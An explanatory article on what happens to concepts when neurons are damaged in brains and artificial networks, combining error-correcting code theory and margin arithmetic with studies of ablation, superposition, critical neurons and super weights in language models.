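# What happens to a concept when neurons are damaged, in artificial networks and in brains

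## Neurons, concepts and kinds of damage

A neural network is a large collection of simple units, called neurons, that pass signals to one another. The brain is a network of living nerve cells, while the neurons in artificial networks, such as those behind image classifiers and chatbots, are numbers in a computer. Both sort the world into concepts, which here means anything a network distinguishes and uses, such as "dog", "Paris" or "this statement is true". A concept usually rests on many neurons, and one neuron may serve several concepts, so losing a neuron rarely means losing a concept. After damage, the concept may survive, weaken, vanish or turn into a different one. Engineers met a similar problem in phone lines and disk drives, and their theory of error-correcting codes gives exact terms for describing what redundancy can and cannot do.

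### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

A biological neuron receives signals from other cells at contacts called synapses. When the combined input is strong enough, the neuron fires, sending a short electrical pulse called a spike along its output fibre to its synapses with other cells. This signalling is unreliable even in healthy brains. In *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*, Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022) take 50% as a realistic probability that a synapse fails to transmit, and add random variation in the spikes.

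An artificial neuron is much simpler. In the standard form, which El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017) use in *When Neurons Fail*, neuron *j* multiplies the output *y* of each neuron *i* before it by a weight *w*, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed curve φ, the activation function:

yⱼ = φ( Σᵢ wⱼᵢ · yᵢ )

Training sets the weights. The curve φ might map every sum into the range from 0 to 1, or set negative sums to zero. Neurons that compute in parallel from the same inputs form a layer, and each layer feeds the next. A neuron's tuning is which inputs it responds to and how strongly, which is loosely what people have in mind when they ask what a neuron "means". A readout is any later computation that turns the activity of many neurons into a decision, such as which concept is present.

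Language models also have a residual stream, which matters a great deal for damage. A transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each. This vector is the residual stream, and later work takes its account of it from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Every layer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a block of ordinary neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one token at a time. Each of these components reads the vector and adds the result of its computation back. The stream at any depth therefore equals the starting vector plus everything the components have added so far, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the full equation. After the last layer, the model converts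 the vector into scores for every possible next token, and the scores into probabilities, as Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains.

A single MLP neuron adds its activation *a*, one number, times a fixed vector **w** to a sum (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). If the neuron dies, the sum loses the term *a***w** and keeps all the others. A wrong term also stays in the sum, because addition doesn't filter anything out. According to *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), whatever one component adds carries on to all later layers, which may use, transform or amplify it.

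### Tuning, concept and behaviour

A claim that a network "survived" damage can mean at least three things: a neuron kept its tuning, the network kept the concept, or the network's behaviour stayed the same. Evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

A neuron's tuning is hard to pin down even in an undamaged network, because what makes it fire can look quite different from what it contributes when it fires. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" in answer to two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. When Shone and Dunlap counted concepts by output, they found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

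Researchers still disagree about how often a neuron represents just one concept. Those who held the older view cited cases such as a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They explained these cases by superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping patterns. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread those cases. The dispute matters for understanding damage because losing a neuron harms every concept it helps represent, though perhaps each only slightly if there are several.

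A concept survives damage if some readout could still recover it from the remaining activity. Behaviour depends on the readout the network actually has, so a concept can survive without showing in the network's answers. This can happen in "unlearning", which trains a model to stop giving out hazardous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had gone through such training on cybersecurity material and found that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Anyone who tested only the answers would have concluded that the concepts were gone. Testing only the answers can also make a lost concept look intact. A network that no longer tells wolves from dogs can still answer correctly if every test picture shows a dog.

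### Kinds of damage

Ablation means removing a neuron's contribution, either by killing or silencing the cell in a brain or by overwriting its output in an artificial network. But a faulty neuron may still produce output, and the main kinds of fault differ in how much of the true signal they leave.

| Damage | Sent in place of the true output *a* | What is left of the true signal |
|---|---|---|
| Death or zeroing | 0 | Nothing |
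| Replacement by an average | The neuron's mean output over many inputs | Nothing about this input |
| Resampling | Its output on some other input | Nothing, plus a false trace of the other input |
| Added noise | *a* plus a random number | Part of it |
| Sign inversion | −*a* | All of it, reversed |
| False activation | A strong signal unrelated to the input | Little or nothing |

Experimenters often set a component's output to zero, which seems the natural way to model a neuron's death. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a model. If a component almost never outputs zero, a sudden zero can act as a strong and unusual signal to later components, which is why *Circuit Breaking* (2023) regards the average output as a better stand-in for missing information. Zeroing a component that is irrelevant to the task may also push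 later, relevant ones outside their usual range. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason zeroing is the harsher method, and found that a stripped-down model had to keep more of its components under zeroing to perform well.

In image networks the order can reverse. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared the two methods on networks trained to classify small photographs and found that setting units to zero did significantly less harm than setting them to their average. A plausible reason is that many units in such networks are inactive on most inputs, so they are often at zero but rarely near their average. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) uses similar reasoning to test setting each neuron to its most frequent value.

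Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that overwriting a component does harm in two ways. Deletion removes information that later layers needed. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or as something unlike anything in its training. To isolate the effect of deletion, they replaced a component's output with the constant that harmed the model least. They tested this on GPT-2-small, an early language model, using sentences in which Mary and John go to the store, Mary gives away an apple, and the model must name the recipient. For the median component, the best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 33.0% as much as using the average and 17.7% as much as resampling. All four methods remove all the information the component carried about the input, so the extra damage, nearly nine-tenths of the total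 for zeroing, comes from spoofing. An ablation result can therefore overstate what the network lost, though the components tested were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and the share of damage from spoofing may well differ for single neurons.

Inverting the sign of a neuron's activation is worse than zeroing it because zeroing subtracts the neuron's contribution, *a***w**, from the residual stream once, whereas inversion subtracts it twice. Neurons in language models also normally use both signs. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that Cammarata treats each sign of a neuron's activation as a "pole" and estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function. If so, inverting a neuron may trigger the opposite pole's function at the wrong moment.

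The *Neuron Persona Library* is the most extensive trial of false activation. It pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B (36 layers of 12,288) up and then down, one neuron at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, just under 4%, the answer was someone or something other than an AI; when one neuron in layer 7 was pushed up, the answer was a smallpox virus. The pushes were enormous, between 0.5 and 1.25 times the typical length of the entire residual-stream vector. The trial used a single question, another model labelled the replies, and about a third of replies under strong pushes changed when only the batching of the computation changed. The trial shows what one neuron can do when forced far outside its normal range, but it doesn't predict the effects of ordinary faults.

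### Erasure and corruption

Coding theory instead classifies damage by whether the receiver knows about it. An erasure is a signal that the receiver knows is lost, like the smudged letter in "d?g". A corruption is a wrong signal that looks valid, like the misprint "dig" for "dog". A reader can see where to be careful with the smudge but has no warning of the misprint, because "dig" is also a word.

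El Mhamdi and Guerraoui draw a related distinction between crashed neurons, which stop sending and count as 0, and Byzantine neurons, which send arbitrary values. A crash is an erasure only if something downstream keeps track of which neurons are dead. In their network, a healthy neuron can never output exactly 0, so checking for zeros would reveal a crash, but an ordinary layer just multiplies the zero by a weight and adds it in. Where the activation function sets negative sums to zero, and in the brain, where silence is a normal state, a dead neuron gives the same output as a healthy one whose preferred input is absent. When that input is present, the neuron's death therefore corrupts "present" into "absent".

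The harm a Byzantine neuron does depends mostly on the size of the false value it sends. If that value can be any size, no network can tolerate even one such fault, because a single neuron in the last layer can outweigh all the others combined. This result does not apply to biological synapses, because each can carry only a limited signal.

### Three copies and a vote

The simplest error-correcting code sends every bit three times, 000 for 0 and 111 for 1, and the receiver takes the majority. Suppose each copy flips with probability *p*, independently of the others. The vote fails if exactly two copies flip, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or if all three do, which has probability *p*³. Together that makes

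3*p*² − 2*p*³

For *p* = 0.1 the result is 0.028, so one error in ten becomes about one in thirty-six. MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* works through the same example and shows that reducing an error rate of 0.1 to the 10⁻¹⁵ required of a good disk drive takes about sixty copies. Voting doesn't help at *p* = 0.5, and above that it increases the error rate. The copies must also fail independently. Three neurons that share a blood vessel or a faulty input can fail together, and the formula then greatly underestimates the error rate.

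Erasures, where it is clear which copies are missing, are easier to deal with. Any one surviving copy is enough to recover the message, so the message is lost only if all three copies are erased, which has probability *p*³, or 0.001 for *p* = 0.1.

In general, the amount of damage a code can repair depends on the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two codewords (the valid patterns of a code) differ. The distance between 000 and 111 is 3. If *d* is the smallest distance between any two codewords, the code can restore up to *d* − 1 erasures, because at least one position that distinguishes the true codeword from any other remains. It can correct only (*d* − 1)/2 corruptions, rounded down, because the damaged pattern has to stay closer to the true codeword than to any other. For *n* copies of one bit, *d* equals *n*, according to Error Correction Zoo's *Repetition code*, so three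 copies can survive two erasures but only one corruption. With more corruptions than that, the code can make the damage worse. If two flips turn 000 into 110, the vote overrules the remaining correct bit and returns 1, which looks the same as a correct result.

Copying is also an inefficient way to increase the distance between codewords. The (7,4) Hamming code encodes four bits in seven by adding three check bits, each computed from three of the four. Any two of its sixteen codewords differ in at least three positions, so it too corrects any single flip, but it transmits 1.75 bits per message bit instead of 3. It protects the message through relations among the bits rather than duplicates of them, so a search for duplicate neurons could miss a code of this type.

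### Redundancy, error correction and fault tolerance

Error correction needs redundancy, but a redundant network doesn't necessarily correct errors. If three neurons each send +1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, their sum is 3 when the concept is present. Killing one neuron lowers the sum to 2, inverting it lowers the sum to 1, and forcing it to −5 lowers the sum to −3, which reads as "absent". A majority vote that counts only the sign of each signal returns "present" at full strength in all four cases. The vote uses the same neurons as the sum, but adds a step that compares their signals and outputs a clean one, which is the role MacKay gives to the decoder. A readout neuron with a sharp threshold can do this as long as no single input can grow large enough to outweigh the rest.

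Tolerance without correction is common, and El Mhamdi and Guerraoui show where it comes from. A network with the bare minimum of neurons for its task cannot afford to lose any, but designers rarely build so tightly, and the surplus makes the network more accurate than it needs to be. Say the task allows an error of ε and the intact network, with a single layer, achieves ε′. If *w* is the largest weight from any neuron to the output, the network is sure to stay within its allowance as long as the number of crashed neurons is at most

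(ε − ε′) / *w*

If the allowed error is 0.10, the actual error is 0.04 and the largest weight is 0.02, the network can lose three neurons and stay within the allowance, because the 0.06 margin is three times the largest weight. Nothing detects the missing neurons or corrects the output, which becomes slightly less accurate with each loss.

Error correction assumes that the corrector works. Zlokapa and colleagues use the term fault tolerance only for reliable computation in which the correcting parts are as faulty as the rest. A brain's correcting parts could hardly be exempt from faults, since whatever compares its neurons must also consist of neurons. If three copies each fail with probability 0.1, and the voter that takes their majority also flips its result with probability 0.1, the final answer is wrong about 12% of the time, more often than a single unprotected copy. John von Neumann's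 solution was to replicate the voters too, which works only if each part fails rarely enough.

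## How far one neuron can shift what a network reads

Whether losing a neuron changes a network's answer depends on how close the top two scores are. Each neuron's effect on the scores is easy to calculate for a simple readout. Suppose every concept has its own pattern, a list with one number per neuron. To score a concept, the readout multiplies each neuron's current output by the matching number in the pattern and adds up the results, an operation called a dot product. The highest-scoring concept is the answer. Language models score possible next tokens in much the same way at their last step.

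### The margin, neuron by neuron

Call the patterns of two concepts **a** and **b**, and scale both to length 1, so that the squares of the numbers in each add up to 1. When concept A is present and the network is intact, the activity is simply **a**. A then scores **a**·**a** = 1, and B scores **a**·**b**, the overlap between the patterns. The margin is the difference between these scores, and it splits into one term for each neuron:

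1 − **a**·**b** = Σᵢ aᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

Zeroing neuron *i* removes its term, so the margin falls by aᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ). Inverting the neuron lowers the margin by twice as much, because its term then counts against A. If the neuron sends an arbitrary value *v*, the margin changes by (*v* − aᵢ)(aᵢ − bᵢ), so the size of the change is limited only by how large *v* can be.

A neuron with the same entry in both patterns contributes nothing to the margin, however active it is. So the neurons that fire most for "wolf" may not be the ones that keep the network from reading a wolf as a dog.

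### Dedicated neurons, distant patterns and close patterns

If each concept has one dedicated neuron, A's pattern is (1, 0) and B's is (0, 1). The margin is 1, and all of it comes from A's neuron. When that neuron dies, both concepts score 0. A is lost but no other concept replaces it, and a readout that must select one can only do so at random.

If each concept is instead spread over 100 neurons, with every entry either +0.1 or −0.1, and A and B have opposite signs in 50 of them, the overlap is 0 and the margin is again 1. Each differing neuron contributes only 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 to the margin, and the 50 neurons with matching signs contribute nothing. Reaching a tie requires losing all 50 differing neurons or inverting 25 of them, since each inversion lowers the margin by 0.04. If half of all the neurons died at random, about 25 of the differing ones would survive and the margin would still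 be about 0.5.

It takes much less damage to confuse similar concepts. If A and B differ in only 5 of the 100 neurons, the overlap is 0.90 and the margin is 0.10. Losing one of those five still reduces the margin by 0.02, so losing all five produces a tie. Inverting two of them instead leaves a margin of 0.02, and inverting a third makes B the answer. After the five losses, A and B both score 0.95, so the network has strong evidence for "A or B" but none about which.

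| Patterns of A and B | Margin | Losses for a tie | Inversions for B to win | Value one neuron must send for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dedicated neuron each | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (normally 1) |
| 100 neurons, 50 differ | 1 | 50 | 26 | −4.9 (normally 0.1) |
| 100 neurons, 5 differ | 0.10 | 5 | 3 | −0.4 (normally 0.1) |

The number of differing neurons is the Hamming distance between the patterns, and the limits on damage match those for error-correcting codes. At distance 5, the readout is still correct after four erasures or two corruptions. The last column shows how strong a reversed signal from one neuron must be to produce a tie. It must be 49 times its normal strength between distant concepts, but only four times between close ones.

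Noise causes errors well before the margin reaches zero. Suppose each neuron's output varies randomly, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is as large as the signal. With five differing neurons, the intact readout picks B instead of A about 1.3% of the time. The error rate is 2.3% after one loss, 8% after three, 16% after four and 50% after five. With 50 differing neurons, the rate doesn't reach 1.3% until 45 of them are lost.

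### When one loss is enough

So far, losing neurons has produced ties but has never made the network read A as B, because all the active entries were the same size. With unequal entries, losing just one neuron can make the network read A as B.

Suppose one neuron signals wildness and another a doglike shape. "Wolf" has the pattern (0.8, 0.6) and "dog" has (0, 1). Shown a wolf, the intact network gives "wolf" a score of 1 and "dog" a score of 0.6. If the wildness neuron dies, the activity becomes (0, 0.6), "wolf" scores 0.36, "dog" still scores 0.6, and the answer is "dog". The lost term was 0.64 and the margin only 0.4. In general, one loss makes B win when

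aᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) > 1 − **a**·**b**

or, put differently, when the remaining neurons on their own favour B. The surviving signal looks like a somewhat faint dog, and some naming errors after brain damage may have a similar origin.

In a language model, the equivalent of a pattern entry is what a neuron adds to the residual stream, its activation times the fixed vector **w** that Shone and Dunlap describe. If **a** and **b** are now the patterns by which the final readout scores two tokens, the death of a last-layer neuron lowers the margin between them by

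activation × **w**·(**a** − **b**)

The model also rescales the whole stream before the final scoring, but this multiplies every score by the same positive number, so their order stays the same. For neurons in earlier layers, the formula covers only the direct effect. Later layers also process what those neurons add and may amplify or weaken its effect.

### Superposition

A hundred neurons can hold only 100 patterns with no overlap, but far more if some overlap is acceptable, which is the idea behind superposition. With 1,000 random patterns of +0.1 and −0.1 over 100 neurons, a typical pair differs in about 50 neurons, give or take 5. Even the closest of the roughly 500,000 pairs should differ in about 27, which leaves a margin of 0.54 that disappears only if all of those neurons are lost. The network can therefore store ten concepts per neuron, and losing any one neuron still doesn't come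 close to changing an answer.

The drawback is that every neuron contributes to every concept, so losing one neuron lowers the scores of all 1,000 concepts by 1%. Losing a neuron dedicated to one concept would destroy that concept but leave the others unchanged.

Superposition also reduces the margin before any damage happens. If ten unrelated concepts are active along with A, their patterns add random amounts to every score, and a given absent concept outscores A a little over 1% of the time. With 989 absent concepts, about a dozen would outscore A at any moment. A network this crowded works only if few concepts are active at once. Damage and crowding also make each other worse. With ten other concepts active, killing half of the neurons that separate A from a rival raises the error rate for that pair from about 1% to about 6%.

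### Do real neurons mix unrelated concepts?

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things, as neurons in superposition would. Anthropic (2023) argued that because many neurons are polysemantic, the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. There was evidence for this beyond the cat-and-car neuron. Cammarata recounts that when Anthropic rated how well a human could explain neurons in a small one-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. An automated OpenAI project the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

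Damage experiments also gave the older view some support. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, used GPT-2 to sort texts by emotion and then zeroed the 30% of neurons most active for one emotion. Depending on which emotion they targeted, accuracy on it fell by 59 to 88 percentage points, and average accuracy on the others fell by between less than 1 point and 30 points. Neurons important for different concepts overlapped heavily. In film reviews, more than 60% of the neurons most active for one verdict, positive or negative, were also among the most active for the other.

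That overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because a neuron that is highly active on all reviews would appear on both lists without helping to tell the verdicts apart. In the margin formula, its two entries would be nearly equal and its term close to zero. Haider and colleagues also use "neuron" for an entry in the vector that one layer passes to the next. Each of those entries is a sum over many components, so we should expect mixing there, and it is little evidence of mixing in the MLP neurons that feed into them.

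#### Meaning that depends on activation strength

Haider and colleagues also found that a neuron's meaning can depend on how strongly it is active. For each concept, a neuron's activations formed a bell curve, and the curves for different concepts often had different centres. In a test on news topics, one neuron important for all the topics had partly separate ranges for them, while another's ranges overlapped completely. They then zeroed neurons only when their activation lay in the range typical of the target concept. This removed the target about as well as zeroing them regardless of activation, and reduced the harm to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points.

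If a neuron works this way, its death may be misleading. Suppose its activation is near 2 for sport, near 1 for business and near 0 for science. If it dies while the network is processing text about sport, its output of zero is what the network would normally get for science. Damage that halved the output would point to business. The simple dot product can't capture all of this, because a larger output always pushes its scores further in the same direction. A readout that treats 1 as different in kind from both 0 and 2 needs another layer of computation.

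#### The 2026 evidence

Several studies in 2026 reached a more favourable view of single neurons. Cammarata's estimate that 90% of poles are single-purpose comes from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, in which about 7% of poles had two related functions and 2–4% were not yet understood. He attributes most of the apparent mixing to neurons gradually extending to related things during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape found in both cats and cars.

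Cammarata also retrained the image model that contained that neuron, keeping its size and training data but adding later improvements to the architecture. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99–100% of those in the new version were. When he trained smaller versions, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things.

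Under superposition, losing a neuron slightly damages a set of unrelated concepts, whereas on Cammarata's account it mostly damages one family of related concepts. Losing a general car neuron would weaken the network's representation of every kind of car, and losing a neuron for one model of car would make that model look like the most similar models.

*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. According to Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, the field can explain under 0.01% of what happens inside leading models. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

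Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provide firmer evidence, though from a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They grouped each neuron's activations by how other components drove the neuron and used its output. Most neurons had a single group or one that dominated their effects. The others had a small number of groups, and the researchers acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic. For example, one neuron mostly concerns Colorado but has a rare second use for tornadoes. The researchers also wrote descriptions of neurons and had another model simulate the neurons' activity from them. At high activations, replacing an ablated neuron's activity with the simulated activity reversed 73% of the recoverable damage, which suggests that the descriptions capture most of what strong activations do.

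Shone and Dunlap's finding that neurons seldom contribute two unrelated concepts at once is consistent with both this picture and a neuron having several uses. If their "John" neuron stopped working, the answers to questions about password cracking and the Gospels would each lose some support whenever those questions were asked. One fault can therefore affect several concepts even if the neuron never contributes them at the same time.

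### How many neurons a decision rests on

To tell which of the calculated cases real models resemble, we need to know how many neurons supply the margin and how evenly, not just how many meanings each neuron has. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured this for grammar. They gave the model Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences such as "The parents" and recorded the margin by which the score for "are" exceeded the score for "is". Then they set all but a chosen group of MLP neurons to their average outputs. Leaving about 200 neurons unchanged was enough to preserve nearly the whole margin. Setting only those 200 to their averages removed nearly all of it.

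The model has close to 459,000 MLP neurons, so fewer than one in two thousand carried this distinction. If the 200 contributed equally, each would supply 0.5% of the margin, and losing any one would have no noticeable effect. The number needed depends heavily on the choice of unit. When Arora and colleagues built circuits from the entries of the MLP blocks' output vectors, much the same kind of unit that Haider and colleagues studied, they needed about a hundred times as many units.

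A second experiment shows, however, that neurons don't contribute equally. Arora and colleagues asked an instruction-tuned version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons that strongly influenced the answer and sorted 23 of those with especially meaningful descriptions into six groups. They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4. Suppressing the two neurons in the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state, so one concept had turned into another of the same type. Scaling the six neurons in the "state" group, by contrast, didn't change the top answer.

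They also tested a single neuron, described as responding to "is" in statements about state capitals. Across 50 questions about state capitals, they multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2. In most cases this changed the answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". A factor in that range changes a neuron's contribution by at most its normal size. If the effect grows roughly in proportion, the neuron's influence on the margin in those cases was at least as large as the margin itself, much as with the wildness neuron above. The neuron was not typical, however, because the researchers picked it for having the most influence in its group. The two answers are also close in likelihood, because a question about the capital of Texas strongly supports both words.

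*do we need sparsity afterall*, an exploratory forum post, reports that changing about five neurons in late layers sometimes flipped a model's decision, while more distributed behaviours took larger interventions. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

Whole predictions depend on far more neurons than single distinctions do. Tigges and colleagues zeroed the weakest 92.2% of activations in a model that sends each token to a few specialised MLP blocks, called experts. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. The weakest neurons differ from one token to the next, so this doesn't mean that 92% of the neurons were expendable. A neuron that contributes almost nothing to a sentence about cooking may be among the strongest in one about Colorado.

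The remaining share is still a large number of neurons. inneratom-ai applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Tigges and colleagues' method kept about 18% of the active neurons, rather than 8%, when the count included an always-active expert that they had left intact. These figures are compatible with the 200 neurons for "is" and "are" because the grammar test compared only two tokens, while a full prediction has to rank every possible token.

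Real models thus seem to lie between the distant and close patterns. Most distinctions draw on enough neurons to survive the loss of any one, but a few neurons can change the result when rival readings are nearly tied. Although many neurons now seem to have one meaning, dedicated neurons with no backup appear to be rare.

How much a neuron matters depends on the size of its term, aᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), compared with the margin, not on how clear its meaning is. If 100 neurons all respond only to dogs, each is easy to interpret, but losing any one of them does little harm. The neurons that Shone and Dunlap found behind a fact were generally related to it in meaning, but changing a few of them usually didn't remove the fact. A neuron that nobody can describe may still change a close decision.

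## Losing a few neurons in a language model

Early ablation studies of image networks found that removing a few units did little harm, or impaired recognition of only a few concepts. In 2018 Morcos and colleagues deleted units from image classifiers and found that units responding selectively to one class mattered no more for accuracy than units with no obvious meaning. In 2020 Bau and colleagues removed the units that mattered most for one type of scene, such as a ski resort. The network became much worse at recognising that scene, but its overall accuracy barely changed.

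Most neurons in language models are just as dispensable. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) set ten random MLP neurons to zero in three small models and repeated this 100 times with different neurons. Average perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by about 0.1% or less. Later components can also compensate for some of the damage. But the same study found tiny sets of units whose removal makes a model fail completely.

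### Three neurons and a collapse

Qin and colleagues tested 21 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They ran each model once on a 30-token passage from Wikipedia, and then 100 more times with strong random noise added to the input. They ranked the neurons by how much the noise changed their outputs, then zeroed them one after another, starting with the most changed, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

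Twelve of the models reached that point after losing five neurons or fewer, and six of them after losing only three. The table gives perplexity on a larger set of Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Neurons zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4 | 17.7 | 1.58 million |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4 | 13.4 | 379,000 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5 | 10.9 | 1.48 million |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.4 | 3.86 million |
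| Gemma-2B | 9 | 12.6 | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6.3 × 10²¹ |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23 | 61.1 | 1,280 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3 | 34.6 | 5,590 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 3 | 17.6 | 281,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4 | 12.9 | 6,850 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 28 | 9.4 | 807 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 3 | 7.9 | 22,100 |
| Phi-3-mini | 13 | 8.2 | 95,100 |
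| Phi-3.5-mini | 13 | 8.5 | 2.67 million |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3 | 18.2 | 1.76 million |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11 | 12.4 | 401 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5 | 11.2 | 3,340 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 9.8 | 96,400 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4 | 7.7 | 2,390 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |

A perplexity of 18 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens. Guessing at random from the whole vocabulary would give a perplexity equal to the vocabulary's size, about 32,000 to 256,000 tokens in these models. About half of the damaged models did worse than that, so they must have been giving high probability to wrong tokens. Missing information alone doesn't explain this, because a model with no information could still spread its probability evenly. Much of the damage looks like what Li and Janson call spoofing.

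A model's size is a poor predictor of its robustness. The largest model in the study collapsed after losing three neurons, whereas Qwen2.5-32B had to lose 45 to reach a tenfold rise and didn't reach a hundredfold rise even after losing 1,000.

The collapse is also sudden. Qin and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B for the capital of France. With one neuron zeroed, the probability of "Paris" was 0.74. With two, it was 0.46, and "Paris" was still the most likely token. With three, it was 0.000005, and 30,697 tokens ranked above it. At that point the model answered this and every other test question with a row of backslashes. By contrast, when Arora and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" neurons in their experiment, the model still worked but named the wrong state's capital.

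The researchers zeroed every combination of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. Perplexity rose from 17.9 to at most 18.5 when they zeroed any one neuron, to at most 24.9 when they zeroed any three, and to 1.6 million when they zeroed all four. The neurons are redundant, since any one of them was enough to keep the model working, but there is no sign that anything in the model detects the loss or restores the missing values.

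The same neurons were critical for any passage of more than about ten tokens, and in all five languages tested. They also stayed critical through later training. Losing the three neurons found in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-72B raised the perplexity of the original, untuned model from 5.5 to 51,351.

### What the study counts as a neuron

Qin and colleagues report that the 72-billion-parameter model has more than 1.1 billion neurons. But its 80 layers have 29,568 hidden MLP neurons each, or about 2.4 million in total. Their paper identifies a neuron only by its layer and an index, so it's unclear what they counted.

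*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts each row or column of the weight matrices in the attention and MLP blocks as a neuron, which gives 1,245,184 neurons for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The rates that Qin and colleagues report imply about 226 million for a model of the same design, roughly 180 times as many. The ratio is also about 180 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. A constant ratio suggests that Qin and colleagues counted each unit many times, perhaps once for every token position, although their passage had only 30 tokens. The critical neurons are therefore probably three in several million rather than three in a billion.

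The damage depends more on which kind of unit is lost than on how many others there are. Most of the critical units belong to the "down-projection", the last step of an MLP block, which turns the activity of the hidden neurons into the vector that the block adds to the residual stream. A critical "neuron" thus appears to be one entry in that vector, a sum over thousands of hidden neurons, rather than an MLP neuron of the kind that Shone and Dunlap or Cammarata studied. It was much harder to break a model by zeroing hidden neurons. In three small models, zeroing the ten most sensitive ones raised perplexity about fourfold at most, and zeroing the top 1,000 raised it up to 37-fold.

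### Vision-language models

A similar weakness exists in models that also take images as input, where a vision encoder turns the picture into vectors and a language model writes about it. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, asked two such models to describe pictures of ten kinds of object while zeroing the neurons they had ranked most important. Zeroing five hidden neurons made LLaVA-1.5 collapse, whatever the object, as did zeroing four entries of the down-projection. InstructBLIP collapsed only after about 1,200 hidden neurons were zeroed for pictures of cars, and 10,600 for trains.

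InstructBLIP may be less robust than those numbers make it look. Lu and colleagues ranked LLaVA's neurons by strength of activity alone, but for InstructBLIP they multiplied activity by an estimate of each neuron's influence on the model's error. They acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set of neurons. InstructBLIP's language part is also a fine-tuned version of Llama-7B, a model that can be wrecked by the loss of a single weight. The figure of 1,200 is therefore better read as an upper limit on how many neurons InstructBLIP must lose before it fails.

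LLaVA's descriptions stopped matching the pictures only after it lost 17–30% of its vision encoder's neurons, and perplexity rose only severalfold. The model could still write, but it had lost the concept of what was in the picture. Without its four or five critical language units, it couldn't produce meaningful text even when there was no picture.

### Super weights and massive activations

A few units probably matter so much because they maintain a handful of enormous, nearly constant values that the rest of the model depends on. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced one such value to a single weight in Llama-7B. Setting that weight to zero cut average accuracy on a set of standard tests from 70% to 35% and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.7 to 1,211. Removing 7,000 other outlying weights, some of them larger, lowered accuracy by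 only about one percentage point. The researchers called the critical weight a super weight and found between one and six in each model they listed. A memory error that changed one of these weights could therefore badly damage the model.

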